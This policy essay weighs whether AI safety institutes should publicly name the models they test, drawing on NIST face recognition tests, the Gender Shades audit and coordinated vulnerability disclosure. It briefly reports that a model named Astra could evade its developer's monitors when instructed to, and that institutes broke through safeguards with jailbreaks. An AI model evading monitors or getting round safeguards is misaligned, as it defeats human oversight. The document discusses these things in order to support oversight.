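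Some claims have probably gone uncontradicted because they were accurate. Developers do publish bad news about their own models. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's and that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to. It also warned that Astra had reached the highest level of cyber capability in OpenAI's own framework and could attack many well-protected systems. UK AISI's later work supports that warning. The blog post accompanying *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models broke through the institute's hardest simulated network, which had no deliberately planted way in. UK AISI ran those tests with safeguards off, so the results don't confirm OpenAI's claims about its protections.

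Sharing results with developers before launch may also keep contradictions from becoming public. A developer that learns of a problem early can fix it, soften its claim or include the finding in its system card. OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent before describing them, and included early results from UK AISI's test of Astra in its own document. Users benefit more when the developer fixes the fault than when it only changes the wording. Outsiders could tell which happened if institutes published what they told developers before launch and how the developers responded, but neither institute routinely does.

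## What speaks for and against naming the models tested?

An institute can name a model without explaining how its testers got past the safeguards. The British and American institutes did this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. A reader who learns that a model answered most harmful requests under attack knows that the model needs other protections, but doesn't learn how to carry out the attack. The text of a working attack is useful to a criminal even without a model's name, because the criminal can try it on every available model.

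Some objections to naming are therefore really objections to publishing the method, which the AI Security Institute keeps partly secret even from developers.

### What buyers can do with a name

The simplest argument for naming models is that they differ in safety, and buyers and regulators can act on a difference only if they know which models it applies to. In December 2025, UK AISI reported that protection varied between companies, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025). A hospital choosing between two suppliers could learn from this that its choice mattered, but not which supplier had better protection.

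Buyers of face recognition software can already use government test results that name vendors, because NIST tests face recognition algorithms and publishes each vendor's scores. IDSL, the laboratory that staffs a Homeland Security test centre in Maryland, advised the state's legislators that agencies should start with vendors that did well in NIST's tests, then try those products on images and populations like their own. It added that buyers should check whether the version tested is the version on sale, because vendors often update their algorithms.

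The main objection to this argument for naming models is that a buyer may judge the current product by a score from an earlier version. That could easily have happened with o1, which the institutes tested before it had all its protections. But a buyer who knows the model's name, version number and test date can ask the supplier what has changed since, which isn't possible if the report only calls it "Model B".

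### Checking what companies claim

Developers make safety claims about named products, so outsiders can compare a test result with a claim only if they know which product the institute tested. Anonymity also lets companies choose which results to reveal.

The US Department of Homeland Security used aliases for vendors when it published the results of its 2022 Biometric Technology Rally, which tested systems that recognise groups of people in places such as airports. According to Biometric Update's *Vendors reveal achievements in DHS biometrics rally*, Paravision then announced that it was "Miami", which had identified 99.8% of people correctly with three of the four camera systems. Several other companies with good scores also identified themselves. NEC NSS claimed top rankings but declined to give its alias, so readers could not be sure which scores were its own. Companies with poor scores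 had no commercial reason to come forward.

An institute could reply that it checks claims privately and tells a developer when one is wrong. This works if the developer then corrects the claim. If the developer doesn't, its customers will keep relying on a statement the government knows is false.

### Do companies fix faults faster when someone names them?

Naming may also push developers to fix their products. This argument depends on the assumptions that fixes cost money, that a company spends more on them when customers and rivals are watching, and that a private warning would not have been enough. The last assumption is the weakest. OpenAI, for example, promptly fixed ChatGPT Agent after a private warning from CAISI.

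The best evidence comes from audits of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) studied how companies responded to an earlier audit called Gender Shades. In May 2017, the Gender Shades auditors tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, through the interfaces the companies sold to software developers. They used photographs of similar numbers of men and women and of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. All three products made the most errors on darker-skinned women.

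On 19 December 2017 the auditors sent the companies the paper with the company names removed. The names became public 52 days later, when the New York Times reported on the study. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the three companies and added Amazon and Kairos. In the table, the gap is the percentage-point difference in error rate between the groups that the software classified worst and best.

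| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | About 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | About 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | About 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

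All three named companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women but no lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini suggested that naming several competitors at once puts pressure on each of them, because none wants to be the last to improve. AFCEA, an American association for military communications, quotes a similar view of NIST's tests, that developers learn better performance is possible when they see a rival do much better. If this is right, the 2024 report on Sonnet put less pressure on Anthropic than a report that also covered its rivals' safeguards would have.

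The comparison has a serious weakness, though, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these photographs in 2017. The two companies may also have been improving, from a worse starting point. Kairos had responded publicly to Gender Shades, which was one reason for including it, so the first audit had probably influenced Kairos too. With only five companies, it is hard to separate the effect of naming from other differences between them.

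The audit also can't separate the effect of publishing the names from that of the private warning. IBM took 66 days to release its new version. If that count starts on 19 December, the release came on 23 February 2018, two weeks after the names became public, so IBM had probably started work before then. A private warning may therefore work well when the company expects to be named publicly later. The audit provides no evidence about warnings where the company doesn't expect this, such as those UK AISI gave developers when it published anonymised results in May 2024.

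The improvement was also narrow. Raji and Buolamwini later pointed to a NIST study of 189 algorithms for a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. NIST has published vendors' names for years, yet Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that demographic differences persisted in September 2026. Similarly, a chatbot developer might block only the attacks that an institute is known to use.

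Even so, the names let outsiders check a company's claim. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. They found that IBM had counted only the answers to which its software assigned at least 99% confidence.

Politicians and investors used the audit as well. Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to three federal agencies about police use of face recognition. Amazon shareholders cited it when they asked the company to stop selling the technology to police, although the first audit had not tested Amazon's product. So a study can have political effects on companies it doesn't name, but Amazon could fairly have replied that the results were about other companies' software.

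### Would developers stop cooperating?

The most practical objection to naming models is that developers give institutes access to unreleased models voluntarily and could withdraw it after a damaging headline. The public would then lose the tests, which may be more useful to it than knowing the models' names.

NIST's face recognition programme shows that companies will sometimes accept strict terms. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), NIST publishes all results under the vendor's name, and a vendor can withdraw without a public record only before NIST receives its software. In return, NIST keeps the software confidential and does not share it without permission. The naming rule can also apply to unreleased products, because vendors may submit prototypes. NIST renamed the programme in 2023 but kept the same participation procedures,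 according to its web page *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, updated 2025).

There is no sign that these terms drove many vendors away. In 2018 NIST reported named results for 127 algorithms from 45 developers in its "one-to-many" test, in which an algorithm searches for a face in a large collection. By March 2023 the test covered 341 submissions from 93 providers, according to Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*. The later total may include companies that had stopped taking part, so it does not show how many left.

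Vendors also asked for more frequent tests when NIST ran them every two to four years, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). In March 2026, two new developers joined the "one-to-one" test, which compares two photographs, and half a dozen earlier participants submitted new software, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported. Seven months later, NIST began requiring newcomers to the one-to-many test to reach a minimum accuracy first, according to Singal (2026), *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*. NIST probably would not have added this requirement if it were short of volunteers.

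Facial recognition vendors have a strong commercial reason to stay in NIST's evaluations. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* calls a NIST evaluation "table stakes" for many public and private contracts, and some contracts explicitly require one. AI developers face much less commercial pressure. They already sell their models widely, and most of the institutes' results remain private, so few customers can expect to see a result before they buy.

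The comparison fails in other ways too. If one face recognition vendor leaves, NIST still has dozens to test, but only a few companies make the most capable AI models, so an institute that lost one of them would miss a large part of what it is meant to study. NIST also receives a copy of each vendor's software, while a developer that runs an unreleased model on its own computers can cut off a tester at any time. And NIST's experience is little guide to how a company would react to a report that its product helps criminals, which is worse publicity than a middling accuracy score.

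NIST's record therefore suggests only that companies accept being named when they would lose business by staying away. Governments could create some of that pressure by requiring published test results for the models they buy. An institute could also copy NIST's practice of settling whether to name the model before testing starts. If every access agreement provided for a report naming the model after launch, no developer could treat publication as an attack on it in particular, though some might refuse to sign.

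The limited evidence from AI itself is mildly encouraging. A year after the institutes published Sonnet's safeguard failures, UK AISI was still able to test another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, before its release. But this example covers only one company, and developers can also retaliate quietly by giving testers less time or information.

The objection is much weaker for models already on the market, because an institute can test them through interfaces that any customer can buy, as the Gender Shades auditors did. Raji and Buolamwini warned that such auditors risk breaching a company's terms of service. An institute would also lose the deeper access that cooperation brings, but it could still publish results that name the model.

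### Could a name help attackers?

Naming the models tested could show criminals which one is easiest to misuse. This would do much harm only if they didn't already know, could switch models, and could act before the developer fixed the weakness. The argument is weak for well-known jailbreaks, because anyone can try them on several chatbots in an afternoon. It is stronger for a new and serious flaw, and a similar concern lay behind the American halt on publication in June 2026. Even then, it is a better argument for a delay than for keeping the model anonymous permanently.

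The standard practice for this in software security is called coordinated or delayed disclosure. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately, the company confirms and repairs it, and then the public is told. Setting a publication date protects users if the company is unwilling to act. *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit v2*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), covers the private stage and encourages organisations to provide a clear route for reports so that they can deal with flaws directly.

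In September 2025, UK AISI and the NCSC considered in *From bugs to bypasses* how far this approach suits AI safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that they broadly welcomed new programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic reward outsiders for reporting ways around the companies' safeguards. The two bodies advised developers to define clearly what counts as a success, fix known weaknesses before opening a programme, and make each report easy to track and reproduce. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* notes that developers also need mature security processes first, or they may mishandle the reports.

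An institute could release its findings in stages. It would immediately tell the developer everything needed for a fix, then publish the model's name, version and failure rate on a date set in advance. It could keep the attack itself secret for much longer, or permanently. Gender Shades gave companies a similar period of private notice before naming them.

AI safeguards complicate this in several ways:

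- **There may be no complete repair.** UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested by December 2025, so an institute that waited for a perfect fix might never publish. A fixed date avoids this.
- **One attack may work on several companies' models.** UK AISI and the NCSC left open how companies should cooperate on such attacks. Publishing the attack once the first company had fixed it would expose the others, but publishing the first company's failure rate would reveal much less.
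- **The developer may not accept that there is a flaw.** *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) reports that AI companies differ widely in whether and how they acknowledge weaknesses specific to AI.
- **Testers may not know how serious a bypass is.** The same jailbreak could matter little in a homework helper and a great deal in a system with access to laboratory equipment.

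A government tester may also have a reason to withhold findings that an academic does not. Britain has a published process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws so that companies can fix them, or to keep the flaws secret for possible exploitation, according to Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*. It is unclear whether the process covers weaknesses in AI models. If it does, an institute might delay publishing a finding for reasons unrelated to giving the developer time to fix it.

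### Rough tests and unearned approval

Another objection to naming models is that the tests are too crude to support a comparison between products. In face recognition, two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and NIST can give every algorithm the same images. Jailbreak results depend much more on the testers' effort and choice of attack. UK AISI has warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

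The difficulty of comparing results across models is a good reason not to rank them, but a weaker reason to withhold their names. If testers get a model to answer hundreds of harmful requests, they have shown that its safeguards can fail, even if nobody can say whether a rival's would have failed more often. An institute can report that result with the model's name and version and an account of how hard the testers tried.

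A more standardised test would make comparisons fairer but also be easier to prepare for. NIST usually lets each face recognition vendor submit software only once every four months, partly to limit how fast vendors can tune their products to the test, according to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*. An AI institute could set similar limits, but its testers would still need to change their methods because real attackers change theirs.

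The last objection is that customers may read a named result as government approval. NIST tries to prevent this by requiring vendors that use its results to state that the results "do not constitute an endorsement", but vendors can still use them in advertising. Innovatrics, for example, used a NIST result to present itself as one of the world's leading biometric companies. It included a chart comparing itself with selected competitors and put the required statement underneath.

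But anonymity doesn't prevent such advertising either, as the Homeland Security rally showed. Publishing nothing also doesn't prevent it, since a developer can mention government testing without giving the results, as Anthropic and OpenAI did at their 2024 launches. Publishing a named model's failure rate would at least show customers that the model had not simply passed.
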